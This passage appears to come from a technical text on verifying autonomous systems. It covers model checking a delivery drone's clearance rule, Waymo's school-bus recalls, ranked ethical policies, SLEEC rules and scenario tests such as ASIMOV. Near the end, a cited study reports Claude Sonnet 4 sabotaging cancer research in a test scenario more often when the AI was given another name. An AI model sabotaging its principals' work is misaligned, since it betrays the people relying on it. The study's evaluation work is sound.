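Engineers can catch the mistake by adding an assertion, a condition that must hold at a certain point in the program. They could assert that `granted` is true just before the drone enters. Fisher and colleagues report that high-end analysers such as Polyspace and Astrée can check general assertions, and one of these tools would warn that `granted` may be false. Checking a second assertion, that the speed is at most the drone's usual 15 metres per second, would reveal that the code can demand 240. Changing the condition to `left >= 16` would limit the speed to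 between 2 and 15 metres per second. Static analysis can find a wrongly implemented rule, but only if somebody has written the relevant part of the rule into the code as an assertion.

Ranges also lose information, which leads to false alarms. Suppose a clearance starts between 5 and 125 seconds from now and always ends 60 seconds later. It then ends between 65 and 185 seconds from now. An analyser that keeps only these two ranges calculates that the clearance lasts between −60 and 180 seconds. If the program divides by the length of the clearance, the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. A more precise analyser also records that the end is always 60 seconds after the start, but this takes more time and memory.

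Static analysis can be exhaustive as Fisher and colleagues define the term, which means covering the whole space of behaviour over all possible inputs. The range calculation above does this for division by zero. They label static analysis "non-exhaustive", which fits simple bug finders but not analyses like this one. An analyser is "sound" if it never misses an error of the kinds it covers. Astrée's developers designed it to be sound for errors that can crash a program or corrupt its data, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. In 2003, it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contained no such errors.

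Such a proof still depends on the assumptions the analyser starts from. In the drone's code, the limit of 120 seconds comes from a comment. If the hospital grants a 300-second clearance, the program calculates 240/300, rounds down to a whole number, and sets the drone's entry speed to zero.

### Checking the agent's own program

An assertion can check a condition at one point in the code. Many rules concern the order of events, and engineers need model checking to verify them. If a BDI agent makes the drone's decisions, they can use program model checking on the agent itself.

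Webster and colleagues used Agent JPF, which extends NASA's model checker for Java programs. Agent JPF runs the agent's program in a sandbox and checks the formula in each state. Where more than one thing could happen next, it explores each possibility in turn. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that this happens before the agent goes into operation, so it does not slow the agent down.

Most of the possibilities come from outside the agent. If incoming messages followed a fixed script, a simple agent would behave the same way every time, and there would be only one run to check. Engineers instead model surroundings in which messages may arrive in any order or not at all. If each of three messages may or may not arrive at every step, there are 8 combinations per step, which makes more than 32,000 sequences after five steps and more than a billion after ten. A model checker can skip states it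 has already visited, but the number of possibilities is still the main limit on what it can handle. Webster and colleagues write that ordinary model checkers take seconds, while program model checkers can take minutes, hours or days.

They designed their agent, the Executive, with this limit in mind. The Executive directs the aircraft through eleven phases of flight, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing in at the destination. It polls seven subsystems in turn, including fuel, navigation and air traffic control, instead of letting them send information at any time. This keeps the agent from being overloaded and leaves the model checker fewer states to explore. Some of its plans also combine several actions into a single step, so that nothing else can happen between them.

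The check showed that a version of the Executive violated one of the formalised requirements, so the researchers traced the cause, corrected the program and checked it again. They then flew the Executive in a simulator, because simulated flights can show where the model of the surroundings is unrealistic. For instance, if a sensor in the simulator sent two alerts in an order that the model had excluded, they could add that order to the model and repeat the check.

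Using the same program in both places was a large practical advantage. In earlier work, the team had built a simpler aircraft twice, once as a model for the model checker SPIN and once as a Java program for Agent JPF, and had checked each version against three properties. They found the Java version more useful because it was easier to connect to the flight simulator. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, adds probabilities to the SPIN model. Engineers can use such a model to estimate how often an aircraft would comply with a rule, which is useful when no design can comply every time.

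### An expired clearance

The delivery drone's agent needs only three plans for the clearance rule:

- When a message grants clearance, add the belief that the drone has clearance.
- When a message reports that the clearance has ended, delete that belief.
- When the drone reaches the boundary and the agent believes that it has clearance, enter.

The engineers check this program against two formulas:

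□(enterGeofence → B clearance)

□(enterGeofence → clearance)

According to the first, the drone never enters unless the agent believes that it has clearance. According to the second, it never enters unless it really has clearance. The first formula passes, because the only plan that takes the drone across the boundary checks the belief first. The second fails, and the model checker returns this counterexample:

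| Step | Event | Clearance in force? | Agent believes it has clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone requests clearance | No | No |
| 2 | The controller grants clearance until 10:05 | Yes | No |
| 3 | The controller's message reaches the drone | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | At 10:05 the clearance expires, and the controller's computer sends a notice | No | Yes |
| 5 | The drone reaches the boundary before the notice arrives, and enters | No | Yes |

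The agent has followed its plans exactly. Its belief was true at step 3 but false from step 4 onwards, and nothing on board could have detected the change.

A model checker can find this run only if the model keeps the real clearance separate from the agent's belief and allows a delay between them. If the model contains only the messages that reach the agent, the second formula has nothing to refer to. This limits what the results for the Executive establish about clearances. For taxiing, Webster and colleagues checked the formula

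□(B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven)

which has a belief on both sides. It rules out an Executive that believes it is taxiing without believing that it has permission. It does not rule out a mistaken belief about the permission, or an aircraft that is moving while the Executive believes it is parked. Webster and colleagues state openly that they assumed accurate sensors and a flight control system that carries out its instructions correctly. They add that model checking can also handle inaccurate sensors.

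The obvious fix is for the drone to store the expiry time and check it against its own clock. The agent cannot wait until the boundary to decide, because the drone needs 25.5 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.7 seconds at 15 metres per second. If the clock may also be up to a second slow, the agent should stop relying on the clearance 2.7 seconds before it expires. The second formula passes when the model includes these limits and the drone keeps its speed.

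A clock does not help if the controller withdraws the clearance early, perhaps because a helicopter has to make an emergency landing. If the notice can take two seconds to arrive, a drone that passes its last stopping point just before then will cross the boundary 3.7 seconds after the withdrawal. Any agent that ever enters the area will therefore violate the second formula in some run. The engineers have to relax the formula by 3.7 seconds, and the hospital has to keep helicopters out of the drone's way for at least that long after withdrawing a clearance. The model checker cannot enforce this, but without its counterexample the engineers might have missed the need for the hospital to wait.

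### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Fisher and colleagues regarded the existing verification techniques and regulations as sufficient for the reactions and rules layers of self-driving cars. The law on school buses is a fair test of this judgement, because few traffic rules are clearer. In Texas, for example, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its stop signals showing must stop and remain stopped.

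Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken this rule. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The cause was a conflict between two rules. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This was harmless until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus and drove it on to clear the way.

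In logical terms, Waymo's cars were following something like these two rules:

□(busSignals → stayStopped)

□(inTheWay → ◇moveOn)

The two rules conflict when a car is in the way of a bus whose signals are on. A model checker would find that conflict quickly in a model where the prediction software may report "in the way" at any time. It would miss the conflict in a model based on the old prediction software's behavior if that software never reported "in the way" next to a stopped school bus. If the two rules exist only as weights in a learned planner, the model checker may have no explicit rules to explore.

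Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September and found the cause in October. It updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Schools counted more incidents than the police did. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 documented cases in Austin, Texas, and had asked the company to stop operating in the area while children were getting on and off buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

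On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the update, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a different fault. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

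As in the expired clearance case, the car had a false belief, but this time the belief came from a person. The car may have obeyed "never pass a bus that you believe has active signals" while breaking "never pass a bus that has active signals". Rechecking the priorities that Waymo had just repaired would not have revealed the problem. The engineers would have needed a model in which the remote assistant could be wrong, and they would then have had to decide what the car should do when its cameras and the assistant disagree.

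In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry has not established whether the repair was inadequate or the later incidents had other causes, as the one on 12 January apparently did. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo says its cars have received no such citations since March. That is encouraging, although a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and report it.

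Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It gives the same two possible causes as for the school buses: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company recalled 4,488 vehicles in November for two other problems. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes, with eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. For the closed lanes, Waymo's remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways.

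The judgement that existing techniques and regulations were sufficient for the rules layer looks wrong, at least for cars like these. Waymo has far more resources than most developers, and its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, yet they kept breaking rules that any learner driver knows. Crash figures could not have revealed this, since the violations in the first recall caused no collisions. Fisher and colleagues could reply that the techniques are adequate but developers have to apply them. This is plausible for the first school-bus fault, a conflict between two rules that a person could write in one line each. It is much less plausible for the second, because no check on the car's rules would have corrected the assistant's answer.

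The first fault also shows why the drone's developers should recheck its rules when other software changes. Waymo's engineers had changed the prediction software, not the rule about school buses, and the feature that caused the trouble had been there all along. If the drone gets a new component that predicts when the helicopter will leave the pad, the developers should check the clearance rule again, even though nobody has changed it, using a model in which the new component can report anything at any time. If the agent has a plan for getting out of a helicopter's way, the model checker may find a run in which that plan takes the drone across the boundary.

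## Model checking an explicit ethical policy

If a drone's battery fails over a town, landing at any site within reach may break some rule, so checking the rules alone cannot settle where it should land. Engineers can still verify the choice if somebody has written down the drone's priorities. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster showed how to do this for an unmanned aircraft in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their program, Ethan, is a BDI agent whose ordinary plans follow the rules of the air. It considers ethics only when none of those plans applies or when one has failed.

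### Ranking plans by what they breach

In an emergency, Ethan requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it may breach, and the agent uses an ethical policy to compare the labels. Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. A principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false, where φ might be "nobody is hurt". A policy is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to breach them, with ties allowed.

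*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues about a prototype, gives the rule for comparing whole plans. The agent prefers the plan whose worst breach is less serious. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer breaches at that rank, and if they still tie, it moves down to the next rank. The agent considers only whether a plan breaches a principle, not how badly.

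The researchers tried this on three scenarios drawn from talks with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the table, a higher number means a more serious breach.

| Scenario | Options, with the ranks of the principles they breach | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail before take-off | Turn left into the runway lights (1, 2); turn right towards a member of staff (1, 3); continue towards a manned aircraft (4) | Turn left |
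| An oncoming aircraft matches every turn | Turn left, against the rules of the air (2); return to base (4); make an emergency landing (2, 3, 4) | Turn left, then return to base when that fails |
| Fuel runs low | Land on an empty public road (2, 4); in a field with power lines (1, 2, 3, 4); in a field with people (2, 5) | Land on the road |

In the last scenario, the road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, because both landings could damage critical infrastructure. The agent chooses the road because a landing in that field could also hit objects on the ground, a breach of rank 3.

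### What the model checker proved

The researchers ran program model checking on the agent in the scenario with the oncoming aircraft. They let that aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so the model checker covered every order in which the agent could try the plans. They checked one formula for each principle p, which in simplified form is

□(B breaches(p) → B othersBreach(p or worse))

Whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan breaches p, it also believes that every untried plan breaches p or something at least as serious. Each formula took 21 to 25 seconds to check, and the model checker explored 54 states. Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would scale to larger problems.

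The 2016 work included another emergency landing, with four possible sites: a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty road and an empty field. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would use the road only if it could not reach the empty field.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, summarise the verified property as the agent breaching a principle only because every other option was worse. The 2013 formulas are weaker than this summary. If a faulty program ran low on fuel and chose the field with power lines over the empty road, all the formulas would still be true, even though the road is the better choice under the policy. This is because the worst breach for the field with power lines has rank 4, the road also has a breach of rank 4, and the field with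 people has one of rank 5. Engineers need additional formulas that compare all of a plan's breaches to catch this fault. The 2013 paper mentions that similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

### The drone's forced landing

Suppose the delivery drone has to land at once and can reach three places: a busy street, a row of parked cars, and an empty field inside the hospital's geofence. It has no clearance to enter the geofenced area. The engineers have ranked four principles:

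- Rank 4: do not land where the drone has detected people.
- Rank 3: do not land where people may be hidden.
- Rank 2: do not cross a geofence without clearance.
- Rank 1: do not damage property.

Damage to the drone would rank last, but all three landings would probably cause it, so it doesn't affect the choice. The planner labels the options as follows.

| Option | Principles it may breach | Worst rank |
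|---|---|---|
| Busy street | People detected (4) | 4 |
| Parked cars | People may be inside (3), property (1) | 3 |
| Geofenced field | Geofence (2) | 2 |

The drone chooses the field because landing there has the least serious worst breach, and it warns air traffic control. The property holds because both other options breach something of rank 2 or higher. If the drone cannot reach the field, it chooses the parked cars, and the property holds again because landing on the street breaches something of rank 4. Three sites give only seven combinations, so anyone can check the rest by hand.

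The geofence ranks below people and above property, so the drone may cross it without clearance only to protect people. If the cars were known to be empty, the planner would drop the label of rank 3, and the drone would land on them. If the engineers had ranked property above the geofence, the drone would enter the helicopter area even to protect empty cars.

### A false belief and a reversed ranking

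Suppose a group of children is sitting under the trees at the edge of the field, where the drone's camera cannot see them. The planner still labels the field with the geofence principle alone, and the drone still lands there. The field should have carried a label of rank 4, and the parked cars were the better choice. The property still holds, because it concerns what the agent believes about its options.

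In the other case, the field is empty, but somebody has entered the ranking in reverse order. Detected people now have rank 1, hidden people rank 2, the geofence rank 3 and property rank 4. The worst breach is 1 for the street, 4 for the parked cars and 3 for the field, so the drone lands on the busy street. The property being checked also holds in this case, because both alternatives breach something that the reversed policy ranks as worse.

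This assumes that the formula takes its ranking from the same file as the agent. In the 2013 work, the researchers wrote the list of worse principles into each formula separately. Someone who wrote those lists from the correct ranking would catch the reversal, because the drone would breach "people detected" even though two other options would not. Writing the lists separately protects against a mistake in the file, but not against a wrong ranking that the team has agreed on.

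Such slips are easy to make. In the 2013 paper's scenario with the failed brakes, the text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as most serious, but the printed program ranks it as least serious. Under the paper's comparison rule, an agent with the printed ranks would continue straight towards the other aircraft. According to the text, the agent turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the printed listing.

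Dennis and Fisher distinguish checking that an ethical reasoner follows its policy from checking that the policy contains the right rules. To check the rules, they propose using scenarios with an agreed answer. For the drone, one such answer might be that it never lands among people it has detected if it can reach a place it believes to be empty.

| Check | Correct ranking and beliefs | Children in the field | Reversed ranking |
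|---|---|---|---|
| The drone obeys its policy | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The drone avoids detected people when it can reach a place it believes to be empty | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| There are really no people at the landing site | True | False | False |

The scenario check catches the reversed ranking but not the false belief, which the separate tests of the detection network are meant to catch. The same limit applies to Dennis and Fisher's check of a robot's decision-making against Asimov's laws of robotics. They used these laws from science fiction as a test code of ethics despite what they call "obvious shortcomings", and the model checker confirmed that the robot followed the laws.

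### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher argue that these problems can remain even if the people affected read the policy and approve it. Their example is a smart home that they had programmed with the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine, which comes from Catholic theology, permits some actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means of achieving a good one.

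In the example, a fire breaks out at night, and the house can turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, to represent the electricity. They expected the house to take both actions, for a total of +9. But people can't see to leave unless the lights are on. The lights therefore count as a bad consequence that is the means to a good one, so the doctrine forbids the plan and the house does not evacuate anyone.

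Each line of this policy looks sensible, and a panel could easily have approved it. The developers had not noticed the problem, and those who first presented the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, which removes it from the chain that leads to safety. A scenario check would have exposed the mistake quickly, because nobody disputes that the house should evacuate people in a fire, by day or by night.

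Dennis and Fisher ask other researchers to work out systematically which properties an ethical reasoning system should have, and they do not claim to have found the right way to verify ethical reasoning. Scenario checks depend on someone thinking of the scenario. The engineers would probably think of a fire at night but might not think of children under the trees.

### Simulating the outcomes first

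Ethan relies on the planner's labels, and in the 2013 scenarios the researchers wrote those labels in advance. A consequence engine instead simulates each available action to predict its outcome before the robot acts. Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built such an engine for small wheeled robots. In a simplified description, it scores an outcome as 0 if a person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. If every action is equally safe for the humans, the engine takes the robot's safety into account. Otherwise it picks the action that is least bad for the humans, even if that means colliding with someone to keep them out of the hole.

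*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports the trials, in which other robots played the humans. The robot never fell into the hole. It always saved the "human" when only one was in danger, but when two were, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended partly on which "human" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

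The researchers rebuilt the engine as a program that a model checker could examine, and put it in a much simpler world, a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that if the robot believes either of the two humans is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, that human never falls in. They could not prove that nobody ever falls, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. Using a probabilistic model checker, they calculated that the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875.

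The high figure comes from the robot's first move. Before it can detect that anyone is in danger, it goes to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second human. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move may leave only bad options later. A delivery drone with a weak battery could make the same mistake by flying past the last empty field because it does not need to land yet.

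The researchers also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. The model checker proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if all four actions are predicted to do so. This result does not depend on the grid or on how people move, so engineers could reuse it if they improved the simulator. They would have to validate the simulator separately, because one that omits the children under the trees would produce the same false belief as the planner's label.

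Dennis and colleagues also note that the engine ranks any harm to a human as worse than any harm to the robot, so it cannot let the robot move slightly too close to someone even to avoid being destroyed. Another limit they note is that the engine treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, which is a problem in a home, where privacy may matter more at some times than at others.

### Rules with exceptions

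A ranking is useful for comparing options, but many ethical requirements concern how to respond to a particular event. SLEEC rules state these in a form close to ordinary English. A rule has a trigger, a response, an optional time limit and any number of exceptions. For the drone's geofence, the engineers might write:

```
when BoundaryReached then StayOutside
unless clearance then EnterArea
unless emergencyCrossing then WarnAndEnter
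```

If several exceptions apply, the last one takes precedence. A drone that has clearance and is making an emergency crossing therefore warns air traffic control. If the engineers swapped the last two lines, the drone would enter without a warning.

The word "unless" is hard to translate into logic. Assadi and Inverardi discuss a care robot that should open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is also highly distressed. Earlier translations treated "unless" as "or". If a programmer splits the rule into "open or undressed" and "open or distressed", the robot has to open the curtains for someone who is undressed but calm. Assadi and Inverardi avoid this by keeping the exceptions in order. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that classical logic is enough to express the rules, check that they are consistent and work out what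 a robot must do in a given situation.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users writes such rules. The group lists what the system can perceive and do, then chooses the principles that matter. For each principle, it looks for a proxy, something the system can observe or do that stands for the principle. In the example of a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home, consent is the proxy for autonomy, and the robot establishes it through voice recognition. The group then writes the rules and may find that the robot needs a new sensor, or that it should lose one that invades privacy. If the group cannot find a workable combination, Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the project a good outcome.

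### Finding conflicts in the rules

Two of the home robot's rules can conflict, though each looks reasonable on its own. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for help within two minutes. If someone is lying on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not consent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. If someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds one minute later, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but must not call until four minutes after it.

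A model checker can find this conflict by comparing the rules in pairs. Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute, but this works only if the robot calls as soon as it is allowed to. If someone falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm sounds, and the robot has not yet called, the one-minute ban covers the 30 seconds left before the robot's deadline.

The second rule has a worse fault, because it bans calling an ambulance without the person's consent, which an unconscious person cannot give. The robot therefore must not call an ambulance for the person who most needs one. Comparing the rules in pairs would not reveal this fault, because the rule does not contradict any other. A different tool found it by checking all the rules against a statement of the robot's purpose. The repaired rule applies the ban only to people who respond, so the robot also needs a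 way to detect whether someone is responsive.

That tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and uses a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a run in which a set of formulas is true. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the problems it looks for:

- Conflict: in some or all situations, the system cannot obey every rule.
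- Redundancy: removing a rule would not allow any new behaviour.
- Over-restriction: the rules forbid something the system needs to do.
- Insufficiency: the rules allow something they should prevent.

Redundant rules can be hard to spot. Suppose one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second requires it to signal immediately that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. If the rules have the same exception for undressed users, the first is redundant. It would not be redundant if the third rule allowed 40 minutes.

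Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress, an autonomous agent that protects forests and a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, worked in small teams to write 233 rules, then reviewed and agreed on them. The rules still contained 62 problems, or more than one for every four rules. The eight also co-wrote the paper, though they had not developed the tool, so the study is weak evidence about how well outsiders could use it. It is stronger evidence that careful people overlook conflicts. The method misses some conflicts that arise only through a chain of later events.

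*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes how the tool highlights the clauses that cause a problem, so that a lawyer or an ethicist does not have to read a logical proof. People still have to decide what to change. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), one rule requires a robot to notify a caregiver and another blocks the message to respect the user's privacy and autonomy. A tool can identify when these rules conflict, but it cannot determine whether privacy matters more than help then.

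### Rules with degrees of truth

Some ethical judgements depend on matters of degree, such as how ill a patient is. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation...* (Dyoub and Lisi, July 2025) expresses such judgements as fuzzy rules and translates them into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as rules take effect. Engineers can follow every route the tokens may take to check the rules for gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicates.

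The example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot estimates the risk of physical harm from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. The six rules became twelve simpler ones in the Petri net, and the structural check found no errors.

Dyoub and Lisi then compared the rules with a reference model that they had discussed with medical experts. The reference model included a rule based on the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, a factor that the robot's rules omitted. A patient with a minor illness today might still suffer badly later, so the original robot could have accepted a refusal too readily. As with the drone's reversed ranking, checking the rules' logic had not revealed the ethical error.

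After adding the missing factor and rule, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical tests. In one, "the illness is severe" was true to degree 0.9 and "the patient's mental condition is bad" to degree 0.8. The rule linking them to high risk had a certainty of 0.9. The calculation multiplies the smaller degree by the certainty, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The test passed because the experts required more than 0.7.

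The other test, which concerned trying again later, failed with a reported result of 0.64. That figure appears to omit the certainty of the final rule, but including it gives 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which also fails. The failure does not show whether the robot's certainties or the experts' threshold should change. Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the risk calculation, so they had not tested the complete method on a working robot.

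### Can a ranking capture ethics?

Under a strict ranking, many small harms never outweigh one greater harm. Suppose the drone must choose between the parked cars and an unstaffed electricity substation that supplies the hospital. The planner labels the cars with rank 3, because there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone is inside, and the substation only with damage to property. The drone therefore crashes into the substation and cuts off the hospital's power. The ranking also does not distinguish a street with one pedestrian from a street with fifty, because both breach the same principle once.

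Engineers can fix each case by adding principles, such as one about essential services, or by splitting "people detected" into several ranks. But every fix requires a judgement about how much of one harm outweighs a given amount of another, and the ranking was supposed to avoid such judgements. Rankings can also fail to settle a choice when situations overlap. One case in the 2013 paper is an aircraft in two situations at once, each with its own ranking. If one ranking covers damage to runway lights and the other covers harm to animals, neither determines which is worse.

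The substation example is an argument only against strict rankings, and an explicit policy does not have to be a strict ranking. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that learns from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. It scores two actions on features such as harm and respect for autonomy, then uses the differences to decide which is better. A large gain in privacy can therefore outweigh a small loss of safety. In one case study, the resulting principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. These are harder to read than four ranks, but an engineer can still inspect them.

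A more basic objection is that people disagree about what is right, so no written policy can be correct. Dennis and Fisher (2018) accept that there is no agreed account of morality and that this kind of reasoning can at best choose the right outcome most of the time. Calinescu and colleagues add that values conflict and that nobody knows when a set of rules is complete. They call for methods that help people settle on priorities for a particular system, including a way to decide when to stop adding exceptions.

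People who disagree about hard cases, such as whether to sacrifice one person for five, still agree about many easy ones. They will agree that the drone should not choose a busy street over an empty field. Licensing authorities also let pilots fly even though moral philosophers disagree. A short ranking is defensible for the drone because the drone has few options and seconds to choose, and because residents can read the policy and object to it. The engineers should show residents the substation case along with the ranking. If the residents want a principle about essential services, the engineers can add it and run the checks again.

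## Scenario tests for learned ethical behaviour

Suppose a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input, chooses the delivery drone's landing site. It contains no ranking of principles that a model checker could examine, so an assessor has to put the drone in situations that call for an ethical choice and judge what it does. Fisher and colleagues proposed a licensing procedure that tests software without explicit ethical reasoning in this way, although at the time they knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer.

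According to Dyoub and Lisi, most work on building ethical machines still had no evaluation in 2025, or only an informal one. Robotics researchers have done more evaluation because they now let models of this kind control machines that can hurt people.

### Comparing the machine with an ethicist

One way to test a machine's ethics is to give it and an ethicist the same dilemmas and compare their choices. The machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. Dyoub and Lisi credit this "ethical Turing test" to Anderson and colleagues. Unlike in Alan Turing's original test, where a judge converses with a computer and a person and tries to tell them apart, the machine doesn't have to seem human.

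A pass mark based on how often the drone agrees with the ethicist can hide a serious mistake. A drone that agrees in 19 emergencies out of 20 scores 95%, even if it landed on a busy street in the other one. Engineers should decide before testing which choices count as automatic failures. They should also measure how often ethicists agree with each other. If two ethicists agree in 85% of cases, a drone that agrees with either of them in 85% of cases is doing as well as anyone could expect.

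A more serious objection is that the drone can agree with the ethicist for the wrong reason. Suppose its network has learned to head for large green areas. The ethicist chooses grass in 18 of the 20 emergencies because it is usually empty, so the drone scores 90% without having learned anything about protecting people. It could then land on a football pitch during a match.

Engineers can partly answer this objection with pairs of scenarios that differ in only one respect. They can show the drone the same pitch with and without players, or put a crowded lawn next to an empty car park. If the drone's choice depends on where people are, not on the colour of the ground, it isn't just looking for grass. But each pair rules out only an explanation that the engineers thought to test.

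### A test procedure for the drone

A scenario test for the drone could have five steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The engineers combine the emergencies the drone may have, such as a failed motor or a weak battery, with the places where it may have them. They include some in which caution is the wrong choice, because otherwise a drone that rejects every landing site could do well.
2. Decide who judges. Several people, including some who live under the flight path, record their answers before they see the drone's. The engineers keep the scenarios on which the judges disagree, but score them separately.
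3. Vary each scenario in ways that should not affect the choice, such as the wording of the instructions or the order in which the landing sites appear.
4. Run every version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input.
5. Hold back some scenarios from everyone who trains or adjusts the drone.

With 50 scenarios, four versions of each and six runs per version, this makes 1,200 simulated landings.

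*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The order of the options can matter too. *The Quine Test* (2026) describes screening 200 questions about values and preferences by presenting the two possible answers in both orders. A question was kept only if at least five of six models usually chose the same answer either way. This makes sense for a questionnaire that compares models, but in a safety test the engineers should keep the questions that fail this check, because a drone has a fault if its choice of landing site depends on the order in which the sites are listed.

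### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks

ASIMOV is a family of robot benchmarks, or standard tests, from Google DeepMind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which tests whether models recognise everyday dangers, such as a soft toy on a hot stove. Staging such scenes would be dangerous, so the researchers took ordinary frames from videos of homes and offices, had one model propose a risky change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and had another model redraw the picture. They based other questions on injury reports from US hospitals or on ethical dilemmas, many of them from science fiction.

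The result was a collection of almost 3 million instructions to a robot or a person. Human judges labelled only 1,140 of them, and only 188 of those labels concern dilemmas. The model under test classifies each instruction as undesirable or not. Its score is the percentage of answers that match the human labels, so guessing would score about 50%.

The researchers also compared 339 "constitutions", which are lists of rules in plain English that the model receives along with each question. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84.3% with the best constitution and 58.6% without one. However, each figure is an average of two tests, and in one of them the model is told to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying any constitution it has.

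| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal test | Test with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws of robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| The constitution with the best average | About 300,000 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Over 90% of the improvement in the average comes from the reversed test, in which a model without a constitution has nothing else to rely on. In the normal test, a constitution the length of a short novel scored only 2.6 points higher than Asimov's three laws, and it scored lower than two rules about being a good person. Detailed rules seem to help mainly when something has corrupted the model's own judgement. Some of the winner's lead is probably luck, since the researchers picked it from 339 candidates using the same questions that produced its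 score.

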